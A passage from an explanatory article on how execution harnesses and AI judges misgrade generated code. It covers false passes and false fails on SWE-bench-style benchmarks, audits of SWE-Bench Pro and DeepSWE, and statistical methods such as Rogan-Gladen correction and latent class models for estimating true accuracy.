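The parser had trouble when a test's result was spread over several lines. In one task from the Django project, it took the description "Regression for #9362" to be the name of the test. Correcting the parser changed the recorded list of required tests for more than half the tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of 300 tasks. *UTBoost* then graded the patches again with the corrected parser and, separately, with additional tests:

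| Incorrect patches that had passed | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Found with additional tests | 170 | 92 |
| Found in total | 176 | 169 |

If the totals count each patch once, the two corrections found mostly the same patches in Lite but almost entirely different ones in Verified. The corrected parser found only six patches in Lite that the additional tests had missed, compared with 77 in Verified.

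With both corrections, 18 of 44 entries changed rank on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. *UTBoost* does not report how many would have changed with the corrected parser alone. On Lite, the parser alone can have had little effect, since only six patches depended on it. On Verified, it accounted for nearly half the incorrect patches, so it could have caused several of the changes.

The top of the Verified leaderboard shows how unequal false passes can create a lead. Amazon's Q Developer Agent was first with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. The corrections removed seven of Amazon's passes and three of devlo's, which left both with 53.6%. If the corrected verdicts are right, each agent had failed to solve 232 tasks, and the harness had wrongly passed 3.0% of Amazon's incorrect patches and 1.3% of devlo's. This difference in *g* would account for Amazon's entire lead. *UTBoost* does not report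 which of the ten false passes the parser caused, so this is not evidence about execution noise alone.

Some of the rank changes reflect only small differences in score. On Verified, for example, the entries in sixth and seventh place were tied at 50.0% before the corrections separated them by one task.

Later work found that weak tests can affect rankings much more. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and regraded a newer leaderboard. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average, and the leading entry dropped from first to fifth. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 means the order did not change. *UTBoost*'s changes lowered scores on the same leaderboard by only 0.70 points on average, and the correlation was 0.98. The larger changes in *SWE-ABS* came from better tests, so they should not be attributed to execution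 noise.

### Why some rankings survive

When Ding and colleagues reran the archive of a self-improving coding agent, the rankings held even though 1.19% of the verdicts differed from the archived ones. Wide margins explain much of this result. The best version of the agent led the runner-up by 13 tasks, so at least 13 verdicts would have to change for the runner-up to catch up. Each version had attempted about 200 tasks. At a rate of 1.19%, about five of their roughly 400 verdicts would change, too few to close the gap even if every change favoured the runner-up.

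The order of the archive's three systems was less secure. The full agent's best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks, while the best version of the second-place system, which lacked self-improvement, had solved 23 of 59. Seven more passes would have put the second-place system ahead, and the reruns changed 23 verdicts. The ranking survived partly because none of those changes happened to fall on that system: 22 were on versions of the full agent and one was on the third system.

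Leading entries on public leaderboards are often much closer. The top two entries that Liu and colleagues compared on SWE-bench Verified were tied, so a single changed verdict would put one of them ahead. If verdicts changed at the same rate of 1.19%, about 12 of the two entries' 1,000 verdicts would change, and those changes would decide which entry came first unless they moved both scores equally.

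## When judge and harness disagree, how can one tell which is wrong?

When a judge prefers the response that the harness failed, either could be wrong. With *f* at 2% and the earlier judge, which is right on 90% of real pairs, harness errors account for about 9% of these disagreements when half the code is correct and about two-thirds when 95% is correct. These averages don't show which is wrong in a particular case.

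### Investigating one disputed pair

Suppose the harness passed response A and failed response B, but the judge chose B. The harness may have wrongly failed B or wrongly passed A, so the evaluator should check both results.

The log from the failed run is the easiest evidence to check. If the program printed 11 where the test expected 10, the code is probably wrong, though the expected answer could be wrong or the task might allow several answers. A timeout, a memory failure or a missing package could be the fault of either the code or the harness. For example, models sometimes import packages that don't exist. The raw log is more reliable than the harness's label, since some graders record crashes as wrong answers.

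Next, the evaluator runs two controls through the same harness: the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the reference solutions for DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks, and at first all 113 failed. So many failures suggested a shared cause. Kim's machine lacked Docker Compose, a tool that the harness uses to start its sandboxes, and once Kim installed it, 109 solutions passed. The other four failed again when Kim ran each alone, which rules out competition from other jobs but not a faulty test, a flaky test or a change in the software.

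If an empty answer passes, the harness isn't checking anything. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* used harder versions of this control, including programs that exit before the tests run and programs that fake the signal for a pass. Its harness rejected all of them and accepted all 421 reference solutions.

Even a harness that handles both controls correctly can fail correct code. In the same study, 257 problems came from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises whose prompts don't give the function name the tests call. The reference solutions use the right name, so they pass. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 12.45% of these exercises from the original prompts, but 79.38% in a separate run whose prompts included the name.

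Rerunning both responses in the same set-up can expose unstable errors. If B passes some runs, it is probably correct, because wrong code seldom passes every test by luck. The exception is a program whose own behaviour varies, for example because it uses random numbers. If B fails every run, a stable error may still be the cause.

Running B on another machine, at first with the original limits, can expose stable errors. If B passes, something about the first machine, such as its load or software, may have caused the failure. If B passes only with a longer time limit, it is slow, and whether that makes it wrong depends on the task. Changing one setting at a time shows which one mattered. But when two machines consistently produce opposite results, as they did for the Django patches described earlier, the comparison alone doesn't show which is right.

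Finally, someone reads the code without knowing the verdicts or the judge's choice. The reader should say whether each response is correct, not just which is better, because on a spurious pair both are correct. A reader who thinks a response is wrong should supply an input that breaks it. The evaluator can then run that input, and a wrong output is much stronger evidence than an opinion. Readers sometimes disagree. In *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), two experienced programmers compared the same pairs of responses and agreed on only 83.2% of them, even though both had run the code.

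| What the evaluator finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| B passes the same tests after a repair to the set-up | False fail from execution noise |
| B gives a valid answer that the tests don't accept | False fail from a bad test |
| B gives a wrong answer on a permitted input, and A appears correct | The judge was wrong |
| A gives a wrong answer on a permitted input | False pass, from weak tests or a faulty check |
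| None of these | Unresolved |

A false fail doesn't prove that the judge chose well, because A may be correct too.

### A missing package in JudgeBench

The JudgeBench pair with the missing package is a good test of this procedure. The task, from LeetCode, gives a list of up to 100,000 numbers and asks for the smallest difference between two numbers at least *x* positions apart. An efficient program can go through the list once, keeping earlier numbers in sorted order so it can quickly find the closest match for each new one.

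The response that failed used `SortedList` from the sortedcontainers package. The harness had only Python's standard library, so the program stopped at the import. The response that passed used `bisect.insort`, which is in the standard library but shifts all later entries each time it inserts a number. Inserting 100,000 numbers in random order could take about 2.5 billion shifts.

The log would suggest that the environment is at fault, because it records an import error for a real package. The controls would look normal, since a reference solution that uses only the standard library would pass and an empty answer would fail. Rerunning the code in the same sandbox would produce the same error. The most informative step would be to submit both programs to LeetCode, which would show whether the failed program gives the right answers and whether the passing one is fast enough.

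*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, the paper that found the pair, predicts that LeetCode would reject the passing program as too slow. The number of shifts makes this plausible, but a timed run is needed to settle it because Python moves a block of entries at once, which is much faster than moving them one at a time.

Whether the harness was right to fail the `SortedList` program also depends on the task's rules. The fail was correct if the task allowed only the standard library, but false if it allowed common packages. The paper calls the label "subjective" rather than wrong, and concludes that it reflects what the sandbox could run, not which algorithm was correct. Under either rule, a judge that preferred the faster algorithm would have lost credit for a defensible choice.

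### Using many models to find suspect labels

The researchers found this pair without running any code. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty from the same set of answers. They applied it to the answers of 114 AI models on 20,986 items from seven datasets. Most items required choosing the best of two or more responses.

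In this method, the probability that a model picks the answer labelled correct is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability is close to *c* for very weak models and close to *d* for very strong ones.

On a sound item, *d* is near 1, because strong models nearly always agree with the label. If the label is wrong, agreement usually falls as ability rises. Half of the weakest models might agree with the label, for example, but only a tenth of the strongest. The researchers fitted two curves to each item, one with *d* fixed at 1 and one with *d* fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fit the answers better. Before fitting these curves, they estimated ability from items on which better models generally did better, and then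 held it fixed so that bad labels would not distort the estimates.

An item's score is the difference between the two fits in average log-likelihood per model. The JudgeBench pair scored 0.170. Over 114 models, that makes the observed answers about e^(0.170 × 114), or 260 million, times as probable under the falling curve as under the other fit. This figure exaggerates the evidence because it treats the models as independent, but many share training data and methods.

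Excluding items for which either answer was defensible, 98% of the labels were wrong among the 100 highest-scoring items, and 95% were wrong among the top 200. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of unflagged items. GPT-5.4 made these assessments after reading other models' arguments for both answers, so the assessments may repeat the models' mistakes. The researchers also reviewed by hand the flagged items that scored above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions.

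The method works best with many models. With 57 models, 97% of the top 100 labels were wrong, but with seven, 71% were. Counting how many of the seven models rejected the label did slightly better, at 75%.

The method flags a pair when strong models tend to choose against its label, whether or not execution noise produced that label. An ordinary spurious pair gives strong models little basis for choosing either response. If their choices split about evenly, the curve is nearly flat and the score is close to zero. Of 37 JudgeBench coding pairs, the method flagged only the `SortedList` pair, because its failed response looked better than the one that passed. The other 36 could still include spurious pairs.

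The method can also flag a correct label if strong models make the same mistake. It flagged six items in GPQA Diamond, and the researchers suspect that strong models chose the same plausible wrong answer.

Some of the flagged cases were false passes. In RM-Bench, another dataset for testing judges, one task is to write a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The response labelled better ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which returns only the second count. It had passed the dataset's unit tests, so a judge that rejected it because of this bug would have been marked wrong.

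### A judge that approved code that could not run

In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, the judge was clearly wrong. The study compared a language model with two further-trained versions of it on 421 Python problems. The trained versions wrote invalid Python in 63% and 67% of their answers, nearly always because they added an extra closing bracket. The study could not establish why they did this. The judge was a larger model that saw the problem, the reference solution and the answer. It approved about 60% of the invalid answers, even though Python can't run them.

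Python's parser, which checks whether text is valid code, can settle these disputes without a sandbox. It rejected 70,239 answers across the three models. Its results don't depend on the machine's load, the memory limit or the choice of tests. They could be wrong if the harness had extracted the wrong text, but the comparison of extraction rules described earlier makes that unlikely.

The study also added an extra bracket to valid answers from the original model. The judge's approval rate for these answers fell from 84.1% to 60.2%, so the judge detected some of the damage but still approved most of the broken programs.

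The judge's errors became harder to see as the number of attempts increased, because the study counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows the original model's lead over the version with 67% invalid answers:

| Attempts per problem | Lead according to the judge | Lead according to execution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.01 points | 22.32 points |
| 32 | 2.15 points | 18.15 points |
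| 128 | 0.71 points | 15.91 points |

With 128 attempts, the judge approved at least one answer to 97.15% of the problems for the original model and 96.44% for the damaged one. That difference is within sampling error, but the difference measured by execution is not.

The execution results needed a correction too. An earlier scorer could not process the assertions in 11 problems, so by design it gave every answer to them a zero. Running the reference solutions would have exposed the fault, because they would also have scored zero on those problems. With the corrected harness, the original model's score at 128 attempts rose by 2.61 points, equivalent to 11 of the 421 problems. The damaged model's score rose by 1.67 points, equivalent to 7 problems. The correction therefore widened the original model's lead from 14.96 points to 15.91.

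Disagreement with the tests still isn't a good measure of the judge's error rate. The judge approved 84% of the original model's answers, while 34% passed the tests, but many of the failures may have come from the missing function names in MBPP. The judge also graded answers one at a time, so the study doesn't show how often it would choose invalid code over valid code in a pair.

### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

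In May 2026 Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE, published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a competing benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

VentureBeat reported that SWE-Bench Pro's harness accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve's own site gives 8% and 25% for SWE-Bench Pro.

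The two figures for each benchmark must be shares of all attempts, although that wording suggests that *g* is 8.5% and *f* is 24%. They add up to the overall rate at which the arbiter and the harness disagreed, which was 32.5% for SWE-Bench Pro and 1.4% for DeepSWE. If 8.5% were the error rate among wrong patches and 24% the rate among correct ones, the overall rate would be a weighted average of the two, somewhere between 8.5% and 24%, not 32.5%.

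In that case, *f* and *g* must be higher. Suppose the harness passed half of all attempts. By the arbiter's count, the correct share would be 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5%. The false-fail rate would then be 24 / 65.5, or 37%, and the false-pass rate would be 8.5 / 34.5, or 25%.

All of these figures depend on the arbiter being correct. An arbiter that was too lenient would make the harness look too strict. For example, if half the patches were wrong and the harness failed them all, an arbiter that approved a fifth of those wrong patches would create apparent false fails in 10% of attempts. In the audit's favour, the same arbiter rarely disagreed with DeepSWE's harness, so it was probably not lenient on every kind of task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also notes that DeepSWE's hand-written tests check what the code does instead of requiring a specific implementation, which would lead to fewer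 false fails. But the company behind DeepSWE had an interest in showing that its benchmark was more reliable.

The sample was also effectively smaller than the roughly 900 attempts per benchmark, because a bad test can affect all 30 attempts at its task (three by each of ten configurations). Seven tasks whose tests rejected every correct patch could account for nearly the whole 24%. If seven of 30 randomly chosen tasks are faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark runs from about 10% to 42%.

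In Kim's check, four of the 113 reference solutions failed their tests, which raises doubts about DeepSWE's own harness. Kim found no record that its makers had run this check before release. The audit's low error rates could still be right for the tasks it sampled, because a random sample of 30 would miss all four of these tasks about 29% of the time. Kim also criticised a separate claim comparing DeepSWE's agent program with others, which was based on one run of ten tasks per combination.

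OpenAI relied more on human reviewers in its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis.

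The researcher and agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark. Because that estimate is a share of tasks, not attempts, its closeness to the 32.5% of disputed attempts in the other audit doesn't confirm either number.

The faults that OpenAI found fall mainly into four categories:

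- tests that require details the description doesn't mention;
- descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce;
- tests that check too little, so incomplete patches pass;
- descriptions that mislead the model about what to do.

None of these is execution noise, though the difference isn't always obvious from a log. If a hidden test imports a function that the description doesn't name, a correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error, much like the `SortedList` program. Installing a package fixes the `SortedList` error, but fixing this one requires changing the test or the description.

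OpenAI warned in 2024, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, that a badly prepared environment in the original SWE-bench can make tests fail regardless of the patch. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists failures caused by the operating system or Python version separately from over-specific tests and vague descriptions. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro has no category for environment failures, so it does not estimate how common execution noise is in that benchmark.

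The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the other 445. Including some unflagged tasks would also have shown how often they call a sound task broken. Faros AI, a software company, was similarly selective when it checked its own judge by examining SWE-Bench Pro patches that the judge had scored highly but the harness had failed. Rechecking disagreements is a good way to find errors, but it misses cases where judge and harness make the same mistake, so any error rate calculated from the results is biased.

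### Judges that see the code run

Judges often do better when they can see the results of running the code. But a judge that sees the harness's output can repeat the harness's mistakes, so it is no longer an independent check on the harness.

Zhuo and colleagues measured the benefit using about 4,700 votes from BigCodeArena, the voting site described earlier. They had 15 AI judges predict whether each vote was for A, for B or a tie, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as logs and screenshots.

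| Judge | Accuracy from code alone | Accuracy with execution results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved. The two that got worse were both versions of InternVL3, perhaps because they had trouble combining text with images.

These gains show that execution results help judges predict votes, but the results may not help judges recognise correct code. The voters had also seen the programs run. If the sandbox lacked a package, a voter might have seen one program crash and chosen the other. A judge shown the same crash would probably make the same choice, and its accuracy would go up even if the program that crashed was correct.

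The effect can be large when the harness supplies the labels. In the earlier example, where models are correct 95% of the time and *f* is 2%, a perfect judge that reads only the code agrees with the harness on 86.2% of discordant pairs. If the judge sees the harness's log and always picks the response that ran successfully, agreement rises to 100%. The judge is no better at finding correct code, and the evaluator has no disagreements left to investigate.

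Zhuo and colleagues tried to guard against this in AutoCodeArena, an automatic benchmark based on the same platform. They warn the judge that errors may come from incompatible software or missing packages, and tell it to read the code instead of penalising a response for them. The instructions for the vote-prediction experiment contain no such warning, so its accuracy figures don't show whether the warning works. The warning would also be hard to follow in some cases, since a timeout looks the same whether the program was slow or the machine was busy.

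An evaluator can keep the judge partly independent of the harness by recording its choice from the code alone before showing it any results. If the judge then changes its choice, the evaluator can check whether the results showed a wrong answer or just a crash. Running the code for the judge in a separately built sandbox also helps, because a package missing from the harness may be present there.

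## How can a judge's true accuracy be estimated from noisy verdicts?

Checking disputed pairs one at a time settles those pairs, but an evaluator usually wants a rate: how often the judge picks the correct response when only one of the two is correct. An evaluator who knows the spurious share *s* can get this rate, *a*, by solving the earlier agreement formula for it:

*a* = (agreement − *s*/2) / (1 − *s*).

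Suppose a judge agrees with the harness on 80% of discordant pairs and *s* is 27.5%, as in the example where models are correct 95% of the time and the harness fails 2% of correct responses. Guessing on the spurious pairs contributes 13.75 of the 80 percentage points. The other 66.25 come from the real pairs, which make up 72.5% of the discordant pairs, so the judge is right on 66.25 / 72.5, or 91.4%, of the real pairs.

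The answer depends heavily on *s*:

| Assumed spurious share (*s*) | Accuracy implied by 80% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 87.5% |
| 27.5% | 91.4% |
| 35% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 100% |

The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately *s* is estimated. If the evaluator knows only that *s* lies between 20% and 35%, the judge could be wrong on anywhere from 12.5% down to 3.8% of real pairs.

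As the last row shows, a spurious share above 40% would require the judge to be right more than 100% of the time. In general, sampling error aside, *s* can't exceed twice the rate at which the judge disagrees with the harness. The best judge in CodeJudgeBench agreed with the harness on 82% of the code-generation pairs, so at most about 36% of those pairs were spurious.

The formula and this limit assume that the judge guesses at random on spurious pairs. If it instead agrees with the harness on 60% of them, perhaps because it penalizes code that looks slow, its accuracy in the first example is 87.6%, not 91.4%.

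Comparisons between judges are more robust. When two judges see the same pairs and both guess on the spurious ones, the *s*/2 terms cancel. The true gap is then the measured gap divided by 1 − *s*, so the order of the judges doesn't change. A measured lead of three points corresponds to a true lead of 3.75 points if *s* is 20% and 4.6 points if it is 35%.

### Estimating the false-fail rate

The spurious share depends on the false-fail rate *f*, and the cheapest way to estimate *f* is to run correct code twice. If each run has an independent chance *f* of a false fail, the two verdicts differ with probability

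2*f*(1 − *f*).

With *f* = 2%, that is 3.92% of responses. For small rates, *f* is about half the share of responses whose verdicts differ.

If unstable errors occur independently at a rate *f* per run, the chance that three runs give mixed verdicts is 3*f*(1 − *f*). Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 patches and found mixed verdicts for two, which would put *f* at about 0.03%. But repeated runs on one machine can't reveal stable errors, which recur in every run.

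Suppose 1% of correct responses always fail because a package is missing, and the rest fail at random 1% of the time. The true *f* is about 2%, but two runs differ on only 1.96% of responses, so the formula gives about 1%. The formula also undercounts unstable errors concentrated in a few responses. If 4% of correct responses fail half their runs and the other 96% never fail, *f* is again 2% but the formula gives about 1%.

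To include stable errors, the evaluator needs a second grader to check the code that failed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a version of this from model training, in which a small model rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based grader rejects. The results give a running estimate of the false-fail rate.

Suppose the harness passes 9,310 of 10,000 responses and fails 690. The evaluator rechecks 69 randomly chosen failures and finds that 19 are correct. At that rate, 190 of the 690 failures are false fails. If the harness never passes incorrect code, there are 9,310 + 190 = 9,500 correct responses, and *f* is 190 / 9,500, or 2%.

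An evaluator who only needs *s* can skip this step by sampling from the discordant pairs and checking both responses in each. The share of pairs in which both are correct estimates *s*, even if the two models tend to fail the same tasks. The sample has to be fairly large. If 19 of 69 pairs are spurious, the 95% confidence interval for *s* runs from about 18% to 39%, and the judge with 80% agreement could be right on 87% to 99% of real pairs. With about 300 checked pairs, the range for the judge narrows to roughly 89% to 94%, before allowing for sampling error in the 80%.

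The second check makes mistakes too. If it wrongly approves 5% of the incorrect responses among those 690 failures, it will report 215 false fails instead of 190, and the false share of failures will appear to be 31% instead of 27.5%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human checkers' errors when estimating a judge's error rates. The method requires knowing how often the checkers err, and it assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

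### Why rechecking only the disagreements misleads

Evaluators with little time for rechecking often recheck only the pairs where the judge and the harness disagree, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, excluding spurious ones, one response really is better in each pair. The judge picks the worse response in 100 pairs. The harness ranks the worse response higher in 50, including 30 that the judge also gets wrong.

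| | Harness right | Harness wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 880 | 20 |
| **Judge wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The judge and harness agree on 880 + 30 = 910 pairs, or 91%. A perfect recheck of the 90 disagreements shows that the judge was right on 20 of them. This raises its estimated accuracy to 93%, further from its true accuracy of 90%.

The excess of three points comes entirely from the 30 pairs on which both were wrong, which nobody rechecked. Rechecking only disagreements can raise a judge's score but never lower it, because the evaluator counts every agreement as correct. The bias grows as the errors overlap more. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only five pairs, and the recheck would give 90.5%.

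Laboratory scientists call this practice discrepant resolution and know it from studies that compared a new medical test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns of its problems and points out that two tests "could agree and both be wrong." When checking every case is impractical, one option it suggests is to check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

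In the example, the evaluator could recheck all 90 disagreements and 182 of the agreements, or one in five. On average, the judge and harness are both wrong on six of those 182. Each sampled agreement represents five, so the evaluator would estimate that both are wrong on 30 pairs in total. Adding the judge's 70 errors among the disagreements gives 100 errors in 1,000 pairs, for an estimated accuracy of 90%.

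The results must be weighted because the sample contains every disagreement but only a fifth of the agreements. Without weighting, the judge's accuracy would be 72%, or 196 of the 272 rechecked pairs. The FDA guidance warns that the simple formulas give biased estimates for this design. The weighted estimate still has sampling error. Finding six shared errors in the 182 rechecked agreements is compatible with about 14 to 64 among all 910, which puts the judge's accuracy between 86.6% and 91.6%. That range is wide, but it excludes the 93% estimated by rechecking only the disagreements.

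The people rechecking shouldn't see the verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested a judge against human labels, but the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels toward the judge.

### Correcting a pass rate

The same problem arises when the evaluator wants to know how often a model's code is correct. The pass rate, as before, is *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*p*. Solving for *p*, the share of responses that are correct, gives

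*p* = (pass rate − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If 93.1% of responses pass, *f* is 2% and *g* is zero, then 95% are correct (93.1 / 0.98).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the correction for judges that label single responses as correct or incorrect in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their example is a judge that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. The raw score this judge gives a model is too high if the model is correct less than 75% of the time and too low if it is correct more often.

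They also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in *f* and *g*. Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks and passes 93.1%, and the evaluator estimates *f* from 200 responses known to be correct, of which four failed. Their formula gives the corrected pass rate of 95% a margin of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if *f* were known exactly. The formula multiplies the variance of the estimate of *f* by *p*² and that of *g* by (1 − *p*)². When nearly all the code is correct, an evaluator therefore gains more from testing the harness on known-correct code than on known-incorrect code.

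Because the correction supplies *p*, the evaluator can also use it to calculate *s*, assuming that the two models' successes are independent. This shows how far a small error in *f* can spread. With a 93.1% pass rate for both models and 80% agreement for the judge:

| Assumed false-fail rate (*f*) | Correct responses (*p*) | Spurious share (*s*) | Implied accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
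| 1% | 94.0% | 13.6% | 84.7% |
| 2% | 95.0% | 27.5% | 91.4% |
| 3% | 96.0% | 41.7% | 101.5% |

The corrected pass rate changes by only two points from top to bottom, while the judge's estimated accuracy changes by 17 points and reaches an impossible value.

### When the Rogan-Gladen correction breaks down

The correction divides by 1 − *f* − *g*, known as Youden's J, which measures how well the grader separates correct code from incorrect code. A test script that never calls its assertions, like the one Farrag found, passes nearly everything that runs, so *f* is close to 0, *g* is close to 1 and J is close to 0. The pass rate then barely depends on *p*, and dividing by J magnifies any error in the inputs.

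Even with a good grader, correcting for its errors can produce impossible rates when there are too few trusted labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labels for estimating one of the judge's two error rates. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero, and the paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

The correction also fails if the grader flags no failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations as failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With a reported defect rate of zero, the formula returns zero or less whatever the error rates are. When the check does flag failures, the corrected rate depends on the check's error rates, which may not have been measured. If it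 catches 20% of defects and reports a defect rate of 10%, the corrected rate is 50% if it never raises a false alarm, but 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations.

Comparing two models adds the risk that the grader's error rates differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J was 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate:

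| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made the raw result worse, and the interval still excluded zero. Estimating the rates separately removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the trusted labels on a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's average score on that sample and on all of that model's answers. Its estimate had the right sign but overstated the lead.

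A harness usually has a J close to 1, so its errors are magnified far less. But applying the same error rate to every model doesn't correct for noise that differs between them. In the earlier example, Models A and B are correct on 97% and 95% of tasks, and the harness fails 3% of A's correct responses and 1% of B's. Correcting both pass rates with the average *f* of 2% gives 96.01% and 95.97%, a gap of 0.04 points instead of two. Recovering the true gap requires a separate estimate of *f* for each model.

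Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values as warning signs, not as tests that a study can pass. On mathematics questions, these figures looked acceptable and the two models were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

The methods described so far require some code whose correctness the evaluator knows. *Latent class models* try to do without it by treating the correct answer as hidden and estimating each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among several graders. Dawid and Skene described a widely used version in 1979.

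A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose three graders each choose between the same two responses, make independent errors, and are equally accurate whichever response is better. Graders 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement *A*₁₂ satisfies

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their accuracies. Three graders give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first grader is

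(2*a*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1).

Suppose grader 1 is a judge that is right 90% of the time, grader 2 is a harness that is right 95% of the time, and grader 3 is a second judge that is right 80% of the time. The judge and harness agree on 86% of pairs, the two judges on 74%, and the harness and second judge on 77%. From these rates, the formula gives (0.72 × 0.48) / 0.54 = 0.64, so 2*a*₁ − 1 = √0.64 = 0.8 and *a*₁ = 90%. The evaluator can recover the judge's accuracy without knowing the correct answer to any pair.

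Now suppose the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. Both are wrong on 6% of pairs instead of the 2% expected by chance, so they agree on 82% of pairs. Nothing else changes, but the estimates do:

| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the judges share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 90% | 96.2% |
| Harness | 95% | 95% | 89.0% |
| Second judge | 80% | 80% | 84.6% |

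The calculation treats the judges' extra agreement as evidence that they are right. It therefore counts their shared mistakes as errors by the harness, which drops from first to second of the three in accuracy.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges erred on the same items and concluded that the panel carried as much information as about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

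Repeated judgments from one grader cannot replace judgments from several graders. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten judgments per item from each of seven models on whether an answer matched a reference. On the part of their data where about half the answers were right, the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent class model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings they tried. Adding a parameter for the correlation between repeats helped considerably, but raised the number of judgments needed per item from three to five.

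Repeated harness runs have the same weakness in an extreme form. If a package is missing, ten runs give ten failures, which count as overwhelming evidence that the code is wrong under a model that assumes independent errors. Zhang and Martinez show that when repeats always match, no number of them can identify the error rates.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders can be enough to estimate each grader's error rates if they grade two groups of items with different shares of correct answers. Each group gives a two-by-two table with three free numbers, so there are six numbers to solve for six unknowns: the share correct in each group and two error rates for each grader. An evaluator could try this with a judge and a harness as the graders and easy and hard tasks as the groups. But the method requires each grader's error rates to be the same in both groups, and hard tasks may well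 cause more timeouts and more judging mistakes. It also requires the two graders' errors to be independent, which fails if the judge has seen the harness's output.

Spurious pairs are also a problem for a model of pairs, because neither response is better and so there is no hidden right choice to recover. The evaluator must either add a third class for these pairs or apply the model to single responses.

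*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that agreement among graders can only bound their error rates unless their errors are independent. The bounds can still be informative when one grader is accurate. In the example of 1,000 pairs, if the harness is wrong on 5% of pairs and agrees with the judge on 91%, the judge's accuracy is between 86% and 96%, however their errors overlap.

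### When is a correction worth making?

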